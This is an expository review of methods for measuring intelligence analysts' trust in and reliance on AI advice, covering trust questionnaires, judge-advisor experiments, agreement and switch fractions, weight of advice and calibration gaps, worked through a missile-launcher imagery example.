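# Measuring Trust and Reliance on AI in Studies of Intelligence Analysts

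## Intelligence analysts, machine advice and the difference between trust and reliance

Intelligence analysts study information that their government has collected, much of it in secret, and judge what it means for the officials and commanders who must act on it. Many analysts now work with AI systems that search, sort, label and write. Researchers have to distinguish what analysts think of a system (their trust in it) from what they do with its output (their reliance on it). The two are only loosely related, so a study of one can mislead about the other. Neither shows by itself whether analysts follow the system when they should.

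### The analyst's task

In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. A military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missile systems in person, so the planner leaves the observation and interpretation to an intelligence service. The service photographs missile placements from satellites, recruits sources and intercepts messages, and its officers work out what the results mean.

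Suppose a satellite image shows a long vehicle beside a shed on a military base, and an analyst must judge whether it is a missile launcher or a crane truck. She can use the vehicle's shape and length, the tracks around it, and older images of the base. Software has also labeled the vehicle a launcher with 80% confidence. A commander may prepare for a threat that does not exist if she wrongly reports a launcher, or fail to prepare for a real one if she wrongly reports a crane truck.

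If the 80% figure is accurate, about 80 of every 100 vehicles that the software labels as launchers at that confidence are launchers, and about 20 are something else. The analyst cannot tell from the figure which group this vehicle belongs to. She has to decide that from the image and whatever else she knows, or accept the software's label.

### What analysts receive from machines

Automatic labels on objects in images are already widely used. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps for the US government, runs a platform called Maven that detects objects automatically. Markham (2026), the agency's deputy director, put its output at millions of detections and its active users at more than 30,000 in *National Security Space Programs*, testimony given to a House subcommittee in March 2026. Those users include military staff as well as analysts.

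Other systems determine what an analyst looks at first. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, Maven directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wants something similar for its data. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* quotes its cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, speaking in September 2026 of using AI to "triage so much more", though he was mostly describing the near future.

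Machine-written text is newer. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a report was written with no human involvement. The AI "coworkers" were still a plan. Ellis expected them to help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards for sound analysis, and Semafor gives his timetable as two years.

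Analysts may also receive summaries of long files and estimates of how likely something is. The kind of output matters to study design because reliance means something different for each.

| Kind of output | In the launcher case | What relying on it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The label "launcher" on the vehicle | Reporting a launcher |
| Ranked queue | The image appears third in a list of 400 | Opening the top of the list and leaving the rest |
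| Summary | One paragraph condenses thirty earlier reports on the base | Using the paragraph without opening the reports |
| Draft | A finished paragraph reports a new launcher | Keeping its claims and its wording |
| Probability estimate | An 80% chance that the vehicle is a launcher | Moving one's own estimate towards 80% |

An analyst can accept or reject a label outright, but she may keep half of a draft, and she can't simply accept or reject a queue. In *Trust in Automation*, a review that much later research draws on, Lee and See (2004) also noted that people often rely on machinery in general by degrees.

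### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them in an uncertain situation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, adopts this definition, which goes back to Lee and See. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Reliance is what a person does with the system's output, whether they accept it, adjust towards it, ignore it or override it. To measure reliance, researchers have to observe or record behaviour.

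The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, treats trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Raees and Papangelis also describe a usage in which accepting a system's advice counts as "demonstrated trust", which other papers would call reliance. What researchers recorded is therefore a safer guide than the term they used for it.

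Trust and reliance also differ in scope. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on people who seek health information from chatbots, describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as involving a judgment in each case. An analyst has one general opinion of the launcher software but may decide two hundred times in a week whether to follow its advice.

Two analysts might examine the same vehicle, which the software has labelled a launcher. The first distrusts the software because she has seen it confuse crane trucks with launchers. But her shift is ending, forty images are waiting, and her supervisor will ask why if she departs from the label, so she reports a launcher. The second thinks the software is excellent, but he knows what a false report of a launcher could set off, so he pulls up last month's image of the base and measures the vehicle before deciding. On a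 questionnaire, she would give the software a low score and he would give it a high one, but a record of their behaviour would show that she accepted its label without checking and he checked it first.

A person may have little trust in a system and still have to use it, as Raees and Papangelis observe. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, discusses such "reliance without trust" and concludes that trust and reliance are separate constructs. Trust still has some influence on reliance, and Lee and See argue that this influence is strongest when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for people to understand the system fully. This is a fair description of an analyst using a neural network. But workload, orders, the consequences of a mistake and the lack of any alternative also affect behaviour.

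*Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a 2022 paper on explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their output), describes the relation between trust and reliance as probabilistic, meaning that trust affects how likely people are to rely on a system but does not determine whether they do. It warns that researchers who only use questionnaires may wrongly conclude that people will rely on a system, and that researchers who only observe behaviour may wrongly conclude that people trust it. The second mistake also has practical consequences. If analysts follow the launcher software only because they have no time to do otherwise, a course meant to adjust their trust will probably change very little, while more time per image might change a great deal.

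### Calibration and appropriate reliance

Trust calibration is the match between how reliable a person thinks a system is and how reliable it actually is. This match matters more than how much an analyst trusts the system. Suppose testers check 100 vehicles that the software labelled launchers with 80% confidence, and find that 80 are launchers. An analyst who expected about 80 is well calibrated, while one who expected 95 trusts the software too much and one who expected 50 trusts it too little. The software's confidence figure can also be wrong. If only 60 of the 100 were launchers, an analyst who believed the 80% figure would overestimate the system without being careless.

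An analyst with well-calibrated trust in the software still has to decide whether its label for a particular vehicle is correct. If she knows that the software is right 80 times in 100, and therefore accepts all 100 labels, she accepts 20 wrong ones. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which requires her to tell the two apart. Raees and Papangelis use a definition that requires people to be able to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and to act on that distinction. An analyst who spots the crane truck but reports a launcher anyway, because the software's label is easier to defend, meets only the first requirement.

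Analysts depart from appropriate reliance when they follow wrong advice, which is called overreliance, or reject right advice, which is called underreliance. Lee and See's older terms, misuse and disuse, mean much the same and appear in work on aircraft and industrial plants. Overreliance puts the software's mistakes into an agency's reports, and underreliance wastes whatever the software does better than people. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* notes that, for this reason, researchers have argued for appropriate reliance as the goal instead of as much trust as possible.

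The standard can look unfair in a single case. An analyst with only a blurred image to go on may be sensible to accept an 80% label, but if the vehicle is actually a crane truck, her acceptance still counts as overreliance under the definition. Averaging over many cases removes only some of the unfairness, because even the best analyst will overrely if nothing in the images reveals the errors. A study therefore has to use material in which a careful person could find the mistake.

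### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking. It is one explanation of overreliance, but an analyst can also overrely after checking. She may measure the vehicle, compare it with older images, weigh the label and still wrongly agree that it is a launcher.

The bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the analyst acts on wrong output. For example, the software labels a crane truck a launcher, and she reports a launcher without looking closely. In an error of omission, she misses something because the software failed to flag it. Suppose the software scans 400 images and flags 12, and the analyst opens only those 12. She never sees the launcher under netting in one of the other 388.

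Omission errors are harder to study than commission errors because they leave no decision to examine. They are also the errors a ranked queue is likely to produce, since its purpose is to let people leave most of the material unread. An experiment that shows participants one labelled image after another can detect commission errors, but it gives participants no chance to make omission errors.

### The judge-advisor design and ground truth

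An analyst who agrees with an AI that a vehicle is a launcher may have relied on the AI or may have reached the same answer without it. To tell the difference, researchers use the judge-advisor design, an experiment in which a person (the judge) answers a question, sees advice from the AI (the advisor), and answers again.

In the launcher case, the analyst first sees the image without any label and records her answer, perhaps with a figure for how sure she is. She then sees the software's label and its 80%, and answers again. She can keep her first answer or change it. If she changes from "crane truck" to "launcher", the advice probably influenced her. If she says "launcher" both times, the researchers learn little about her reliance, although her confidence may have risen. Some people change their minds on a second look even without advice, so a careful study also includes a group that answers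 twice with no advice in between.

The drawback of this design is that the first answer is artificial. At work, an analyst whose software has directed her to a vehicle sees the image and the label together, and nobody asks her to commit to an answer beforehand. Having to do so may make her think harder than she usually would, or it may make her stubborn. A concurrent protocol, in which the advice is present from the start, is closer to the job, but researchers lose the record of what she would have said alone. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential protocol, in which the first answer comes before the advice, and 4 used a concurrent one, with some using both.

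Researchers can measure how far the analyst moved toward the advice by comparing it with her answers before and after she saw it. To judge whether she should have moved, they also need the ground truth, or correct answer. In an experiment, they can use images of vehicles they have already identified by other means. In real intelligence work, the correct answer may arrive years later or never, so overreliance and underreliance are much harder to establish there than a change in the analyst's answer.

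### The human check

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs agencies to make the most advanced AI models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Commanders and the heads of agencies remain accountable for lawful use. The memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing AI systems. A test of the launcher software alone could establish that it is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of image. It would not show what analysts do about the other 20%, which the safety of the arrangement depends on.

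Officials commonly answer that a person will stay involved. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026) reports that NGA's director, Lt. Gen. Michelle Bredenkamp, told a conference in May 2026 that people would stay "in the loop on decisions that matter the most". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said using the models would always require a human to "double-, triple-check", but he was speaking of compliance with the law, not of whether the analysis was right. And according to Breaking Defense, Bredenkamp's predecessor, Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, in 2025 described a label reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) for products that go out without human involvement.

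Even when a person checks the software's output before it goes into a report, her presence is weak evidence that the check works. Suppose two analysts each review 100 launcher labels. One examines every vehicle, and the other approves every label without looking. Their decisions are identical when the software is right and differ only on the labels that are wrong. The check works only if the analyst disagrees with the software when she should, and an agency cannot establish that by confirming that someone was at the desk.

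A satisfaction survey does not settle it either, because analysts may like the launcher software for its accuracy or because it saves them the trouble of looking. Figures on use and speed have the same weakness. Markham told Congress that, according to military commands, Maven had cut the time needed to detect an object of interest by as much as 80% in some cases. That may well be a real gain, but people who accept detections without examining them also work fast. Telling the two apart requires recording what analysts do when the software is wrong, and few such studies with working analysts are public.

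## Asking analysts whether they trust a system

The simplest way to learn what an analyst thinks of an AI system is to ask her. Researchers do this with questionnaires, quick ratings repeated while she works, or interviews about an incident at work. These methods are cheap, and they can be used even when nobody knows the correct answers to the analyst's task. However, researchers have found that the responses only weakly predict behaviour.

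### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force, first described it, but most researchers cite the 2000 journal version by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. The scale has twelve statements about a particular system, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". Participants rate each one from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers reverse the ratings on the negative statements, so that a 2 for "deceptive" counts as a 6, and then average all twelve.

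In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores on the scale change with the quality of a system. They recruited 270 Americans online and had each read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. Average scores for the good and bad versions differed by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, which is a very large gap. The scale can therefore distinguish an obviously good system from an obviously bad one. The study did not test whether it can detect the smaller differences an agency is more likely to be comparing, such as between software that is right 80% of the time and software that is right 75% of the time.

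The scale also has faults in its construction. According to *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, the developers tested single words but published statements. They did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements. *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original version skews towards positive ratings. An average a little above the midpoint of 4 is therefore weak evidence that analysts trust a system.

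A single score can also hide mixed views. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, but McGrath and colleagues found that the statements fall into two groups, with one statement belonging partly to both. An analyst might consider the launcher software dependable on ordinary images but be very wary of it where the enemy uses decoys. If she gives high ratings to both the positive and the negative statements, her average will be in the middle, just like that of a colleague with no opinion. It is safer to also report the two groups separately.

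Some of the wording may also mean something different to an analyst. Adversaries build dummy launchers to deceive analysts, so "deceptive" is a professional term for them, and an analyst might apply it to software that dummies easily fool. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undo the validation. A study that changes the wording should at least publish the changes and test them on a few analysts before using them.

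A newer questionnaire by Körber has 19 statements, which HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) reproduces. They include "The system works reliably", "The developers are trustworthy" and "I already know similar systems". The last is about familiarity, and an analyst may know similar systems well because they have failed her. Other questionnaires cover behaviour. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes one by Hou and colleagues that separates reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use of generative AI. This comes closer to measuring reliance, but people who use a system thoughtlessly may be the least likely to notice that they do.

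### Ratings during a task

Asking analysts to respond to twelve statements after every image is impractical, so researchers usually give the full scale once, at the end. The resulting score combines an analyst's opinion of the software's good work in the morning with her opinion of its mistakes in the afternoon. To track changes in trust, researchers pause the task, perhaps after every twenty images, and ask for a single trust rating. These ratings can show how far her trust drops after the software mislabels a crane truck as a launcher, and how long it takes to recover.

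Many researchers write their own single question to measure trust, which makes their results hard to compare. McGrath and colleagues offer a compromise, a three-statement version of the Jian scale. In two further studies, it predicted people's intentions to rely on an AI much as the full scale did.

Pausing also changes the task, because an analyst who has just thought about whether she trusts the software may look harder at the next label. If the study has room, a second group should do the same work without ratings, so that researchers can see whether the questions affected behaviour.

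### Interviews about past incidents

A questionnaire covers only the reasons for trust that its designers thought of. In a study published in 2022, Dorton and Harper instead asked people who worked in US intelligence to describe an occasion when they had gained or lost trust in an AI system at work. They used the critical incident technique, in which the interviewer asks about a specific event rather than for general opinions. Each participant described one incident, except for one who described two, for a total of 30. The participants included intelligence collectors as well as analysts, and they had worked in many military and intelligence organisations.

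The most common factors were how well the system performed and whether people could understand its output, and most incidents involved more than one factor. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, re-examined the same incidents and found 27 cases in which trust had depended on how other people dealt with the system. Ten were about who had helped to develop the system. Participants trusted it more if users or subject experts had been involved, and less if the developers had worked without them. Seven were about the data. One participant lost trust because the people labelling the training data could not answer "I don't know". In four cases, someone outside the system had checked its output, as when another intelligence cell confirmed a threat the AI had identified.

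Two participants lost trust in an AI because their colleagues could no longer recognise its errors. The colleagues had come to depend on it and had stopped keeping up the knowledge they needed to check it. A questionnaire would have recorded only a low score from these two participants, and a researcher might have concluded that the algorithm needed work.

ELATE is a list of questions for AI developers from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. It quotes other remarks from the interviews (MITRE, 2024). One user had spent hours a day combing through reports and found it hard to locate anything relevant, "so I used it less frequently". The immediate reason this user relied on the system less was the work involved.

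This method cannot uncover the errors that matter most, because an analyst who followed a wrong label and never found out has no incident to report. Dorton and Harper also asked only about occasions when trust had changed, so their counts cannot show how common any cause is among analysts, and they had no logs to check people's memories against. Dorton also suggests that some of the cases may not be about trust. Badly labelled training data, for instance, may simply be a sign that a system will perform badly.

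The incidents also date from before analysts had today's language models, whose outputs can express uncertainty in words, numbers or graphics. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) presents a design for a study of how analysts interpret such expressions of uncertainty from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. The researchers, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, planned to interview analysts at four national laboratories, first about how they handle uncertainty in their present work and then about sample outputs that express uncertainty in different formats. The report appeared in July 2025, before any interviews, so it contains no findings about analysts.

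Dreslin and Baweja's review of earlier work includes one relevant result, from Dhami and colleagues (2025), who compared verbal and visual expressions of probability in intelligence analysis. They found that analysts were slightly more sensitive to the words but inconsistent with every format. If two analysts read the same "80%" differently, they can report equal trust in the launcher software while believing different things about it. Dreslin and Baweja's interviews could reveal such differences. They propose a later experiment that would measure trust, reliance and accuracy together to learn whether a format changes what analysts do.

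### How well stated trust predicts behaviour

Researchers usually describe the relation between trust scores and reliance with a correlation, written *r*. It is 0 if the two have no linear relation and 1 if they rise together in a perfect line, and its square gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of, or agreement with, automated systems. The weighted average was .15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in behaviour. The correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, and the highest came from an experiment with six people.

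The average is rough because several of the correlations come from the same participants and at least one paper left out a result that was not statistically significant. But neither problem suggests that the true figure is large, and a study with a current design found something similar. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 online participants to judge whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Trust scores correlated at .25 with how often participants' final answers matched the AI's. Among those who answered before seeing the advice, trust scores also correlated at .25 with how often they changed to the AI's answer. A correlation of that size explains about 6% of the variation. Participants who said they knew the subject well reported more trust in the AI but followed it no more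 than the others did.

It may help to ask analysts about a specific kind of trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with conversational AI, measured several kinds. Only trust in the AI's competence predicted people's decisions after they had talked to it, and the effect was small.

Group averages show a different pattern from individual scores. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of Patton's review, looked separately at experiments in which researchers varied how reliable the automation was. Greater reliability raised both trust ratings and use, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. An agency that surveys its analysts after upgrading the launcher software may therefore see a real improvement in trust but overestimate how much the analysts' behaviour has changed.

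The same may happen in reverse when a system gets worse. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately exposed people to AI errors. After the errors, reported trust fell more than reliance did, and people kept following bad advice. In another study, describing a decision as riskier lowered stated trust in the AI more than it lowered reliance. These are only two experiments, and a one-point drop on a rating scale is hard to compare with a drop of five percentage points in acceptance. Still, they are a reason not to assume that analysts who complain about the launcher software after a well-known mistake have started checking its labels.

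### Why people rely on systems they do not trust

The analyst from the previous section who reported a launcher despite distrusting the software was short of time and had a supervisor to answer to. She would have had even less choice if she had been ordered to use it. Patton cites earlier theory that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to choose or cannot judge how much the automation is helping them. Many studies find that people rely on automation more as tasks get harder, but the few that Patton could use to compare trust and reliance under different workloads gave mixed results.

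Analysts may also accept a label they seriously doubt because checking it takes time, such as ten minutes to pull up older images of a base. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) similarly thought human experts more competent than AI but turned to AI more often because it was available and easy to ask. One student who called AI terrible at maths said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

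An analyst's confidence in her own ability also matters. In Patton's own experiments, which included a task of detecting hostile ships, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. Two analysts can give the launcher software the same trust score but use it differently because one of them has spent ten years identifying missile launchers. A study that asks about trust should therefore also ask analysts how well they think they would do alone. Differences in self-confidence may explain why, for example, West Point cadets and members of the public reported similar trust in an AI but behaved differently.

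Part of the gap comes from the measurement itself, because a trust score combines many cases into one number. Suppose an analyst accepts nearly every label on sharp images and rejects most labels on blurred ones. Asked for one rating, she picks something in the middle, which does not describe her behaviour on either kind of image. If this week's images are mostly sharp, she will accept most labels even though her opinion has not changed. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about sharp and blurred images separately and comparing each rating with behaviour on the same kind of image.

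### Comparing expected accuracy with measured accuracy

A score of 5 out of 7 cannot show whether an analyst trusts the software too much, because no point on the scale corresponds to a particular level of performance. A percentage can. Researchers ask the analyst how many of the next 100 vehicles labelled as launchers will really be launchers, and then subtract the share that testers find to be correct:

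**calibration gap = expected accuracy − measured accuracy**

If an analyst expects the software to get 90% right and it gets 75% right, the gap is +15 points and she overtrusts it. If she expects 60%, the gap is −15 points and she undertrusts it.

An analyst's estimate of the software's accuracy and the measured accuracy have to refer to the same thing. "How accurate is the software?" is too vague, since one analyst will think of wrong labels and another of launchers that the software missed. It is better to ask separately how many of its launcher labels are right and how many of the real launchers it finds. The testers also need enough vehicles to measure accuracy precisely. With 100 vehicles, a measured accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so a 15-point gap between the estimate and the measurement is probably real. With 20 vehicles, the margin is about 19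 points, and the same gap could be chance.

Averages can hide large errors. If one analyst expects the software to be right 95% of the time and another expects 55%, their average matches its actual accuracy of 75%, although each is wrong by 20 points. Researchers should therefore also report the average size of the gap between expected and actual accuracy, ignoring its sign. Averaging can also hide a single analyst's errors. Suppose half the images are sharp and half are blurred, and the software is right on 95% of the sharp ones and 55% of the blurred ones. An analyst who expects 75% on both has an overall gap of zero, but she undertrusts the software on sharp images and overtrusts it on blurred ones, where she most needs to be careful.

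The calculation is easy, yet Fike and colleagues found no formal analysis of calibration in any of their six studies. Intelligence analysts seldom learn whether a label was right, so they have little on which to base an estimate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely more on an AI that was always right than on one that was always wrong. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. A large calibration gap among analysts may therefore reflect a lack of feedback, which an agency could fix by showing them the test results.

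### What self-report is still good for

Trust ratings are better at predicting whether people will want to use a tool at all. In the experiments with written descriptions, McGrath and colleagues could explain more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a system once they included trust scores. That figure overstates the scale's predictive power, because participants stated their trust and their intentions one after the other, about a system they had only read about. But *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) also found across 40 studies that trust and attitudes predicted the intention to use AI. In the report that accompanies ELATE, MITRE argues that people will work around a tool they distrust, or refuse to use it, however well it performs. An agency about to buy launcher software for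 a thousand analysts therefore has good reason to ask some of them first whether they trust it.

Self-report can also explain the behaviour recorded in a log. If an analyst accepts 98 out of 100 labels, the log cannot show whether she trusts the software, has no time to check it or thinks her supervisor wants her to agree. Distrust can do harm even when it leaves her decisions unchanged. Patton suggests that people who must depend on a system they distrust may feel more stress and spend more attention watching it, leaving less for their other work. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected people's opinions as well as recording their behaviour.

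## Measuring how far analysts follow advice: agreement, switching and weight of advice

Researchers measure how far analysts follow an AI system by comparing their answers with its output. For yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, the usual measures are the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. For numerical estimates, such as the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, researchers use the weight of advice. All three measure how much people follow advice, whether or not it is right.

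### Agreement fraction

The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's:

**agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers**

Suppose Analyst A decides whether each of 200 images shows a launcher. The software labels 160 of them correctly. She answers first without its labels, then sees each label and answers again. Her first answers match the software's on 132 images and differ on 68. She then switches to the software's answer on 38 of the 68 and keeps her other answers. Her final answers match on 132 + 38 = 170 images, so her agreement fraction is 170/200, or 85%.

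Of the 170 matches, 132 existed before she had seen any advice, so the labels can have produced at most 38. Her 85% agreement with the software therefore overstates how often she follows it.

Any two competent judges will agree often. If an analyst and the software are each right on 80% of yes-or-no images and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of the images without seeing each other's answers. If the agency then upgrades the software so that it is right on 95%, agreement will rise to 77%, even though the analyst still hasn't seen the software's answers.

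Even so, 8 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use the measure. It doesn't require a first answer from the analyst, so an agency can calculate it from records of ordinary work. It is also more informative when researchers compare two groups who judge the same images, because the agreement that would have occurred without the advice should be about the same in both.

### Switch fraction

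The switch fraction leaves out the cases where the person agreed with the AI from the start:

**switch fraction = first answers changed to the AI's ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's**

For Analyst A, this is 38/68, or 56%. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), which used both measures, describes switching as the stricter one because it counts only cases where a person had to deliberately change an answer.

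Agreement and switching rates can differ a great deal. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 online participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI's answer and then chose again. The AI was right on two thirds of the questions. Participants' final answers matched the AI's 66.5% of the time, but when they had first disagreed with it, they switched only 45.3% of the time.

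Differences between people can also look smaller when measured by agreement than by switching. In the first set of questions, participants who overestimated their performance had an agreement fraction of 0.59, compared with 0.69 for those who judged it accurately. The two groups' switch fractions were 0.32 and 0.53, a gap about twice as large.

Analyst A changed her answer to the software's on 38 images, which is 56% of the 68 where the software contradicted her first answer and 19% of all 200. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch fraction in their main text as a percentage of decisions, but the formula in their appendix divides by initial disagreements only. A study should therefore state its denominator, and preferably publish all three counts (38, 68 and 200) so that readers can calculate either figure.

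Readers can also use the counts to distinguish analysts who have the same agreement fraction. Suppose a colleague first agrees with the software on 160 images and switches to its answer on 10 of the other 40. He also ends with 170 matches, but his switch fraction is 25%.

Using only the disagreements leaves less data. Analyst A's 56% is based on 68 images and has a margin of error of about 12 points. If she had disagreed on only 20 images, the margin would be about 22 points, and if she had never disagreed, she would have no switch fraction. Researchers who want a precise figure need many images, or images on which analysts and the software are likely to differ. The second option takes fewer images, but they will probably be harder than the ones analysts usually see, and analysts may switch to the software's answer more readily on them.

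Switching is also harder to measure when there are more than two possible answers. An analyst might first say "crane truck", see the software's label "launcher" and settle on "fuel truck". The label may well have made her reconsider, but she did not switch to it. Such changes are worth reporting separately.

### The no-advice control

To estimate how many of Analyst A's 38 switches would have happened without the labels, researchers need a control group that answers twice with no advice in between. This group should get the same images, the same amount of time and the same invitation to revise.

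The software also labels the images for the control group, but the researchers hide the labels. Suppose the control analysts, on their second look, change 12% of the first answers that differ from the hidden labels. At that rate, Analyst A would have changed about 8 of her 68 answers without advice. That leaves about 30 switches, or 44%, that the labels plausibly caused. The comparison is rough for one person because the 12% comes from other people, but it works well for group averages.

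The control rate has to come from images where the first answer and the hidden label differ. People are more likely to reconsider answers they are unsure of, which are also the ones most likely to conflict with the software. A rate calculated over all 200 images would probably be too low, which would exaggerate the effect of the advice.

Without such a control, ordinary inconsistency can be mistaken for reliance. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on people who received AI advice. In two of them, doctors had diagnosed growths in 504 video clips of colonoscopies and then, at least two weeks later, diagnosed the same clips with an AI's advice. Berger and colleagues count a switch to the AI's diagnosis as acceptance of its advice. But a doctor may diagnose the same clip differently on two days for no particular reason, and some of those changes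 will match the AI's diagnosis by chance.

In another of their datasets, dermatologists diagnosed 15 images without AI, including one repeat. Researchers who cannot run a full control group could repeat more images to measure how often analysts judge the same image differently without AI.

A group that receives advice from a person cannot replace a control group that receives no advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had military cadets identify a target, receive advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and then reconsider. Comparing the two kinds of advice can show whether people respond differently to an algorithm, but not how often they would have revised their answers without advice, since people also change their answers to match a human analyst's.

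### Weight of advice

An analyst can move towards the software's view without adopting it. To measure this, researchers ask for a number before and after the advice and calculate the weight of advice (WOA):

**WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

Suppose an analyst first puts the chance that a vehicle is a launcher at 30%. The software puts it at 70%, and she revises her estimate to 40%. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between her estimate and the software's, so her WOA is 10/40, or 0.25. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis prints the fraction upside down, which would give 4.)

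| What the analyst does | First estimate | Advice | Final estimate | WOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advice | 30% | 70% | 30% | 0 |
| Moves part of the way | 30% | 70% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Adopts the advice | 30% | 70% | 70% | 1 |
| Moves away from it | 30% | 70% | 20% | −0.25 |
| Overshoots it | 30% | 70% | 80% | 1.25 |
| Already agrees with it | 70% | 70% | 70% | Undefined |

According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies typically find an average weight of advice (WOA) of about 0.3, meaning that people give their own estimate more than twice the weight of the advice. The figure depends on the task, so it is not a standard for judging analysts. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked online participants to estimate how many people were in a photograph. In their first experiment,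 WOA was about 0.15 higher for the harder photographs. It was also about 0.11 higher when participants believed the advice came from an algorithm than when they believed the same number was the average guess of 5,000 people.

**Advice that equals the first estimate.** If an analyst's first estimate is 70% and the software also advises 70%, the WOA formula divides by zero. As *Belief Revision and Delusions* points out, keeping one's answer and following the advice then look the same. Researchers usually drop these cases. They made up 2.33% of answers in *Belief Revision and Delusions* and 0.67% in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, but they could be much more common among analysts who round to the nearest 10%. Advice that is close to the first estimate can also produce extreme values. An analyst who starts at 68%, sees advice of 70% and ends at 75% has a WOA of 3.5, although she moved only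 seven points.

**Movement away from the advice.** An analyst who lowers her estimate from 30% to 20% after seeing advice of 70% has a WOA of −0.25. Some researchers ignore the signs and divide the size of the change by the size of the gap, which gives her +0.25, the same score as a colleague who moved equally far towards the advice. Bogert and colleagues print this version of the formula, but they also report excluding values below −1, which it cannot produce.

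**Overshooting.** *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports that people go past the advice, which gives a WOA above 1, in about 6% of cases in the literature. Researchers have no agreed way of handling this. That study set values above 1 to 1. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* moved every value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end, and *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* removed such cases. *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* removed only values above 1.3 or below -1.3, then moved any remaining extreme values inward. An analyst's WOA of 1.25 would therefore become 1 in the first two studies, be removed in the third and probably stay at 1.25 in the fourth.

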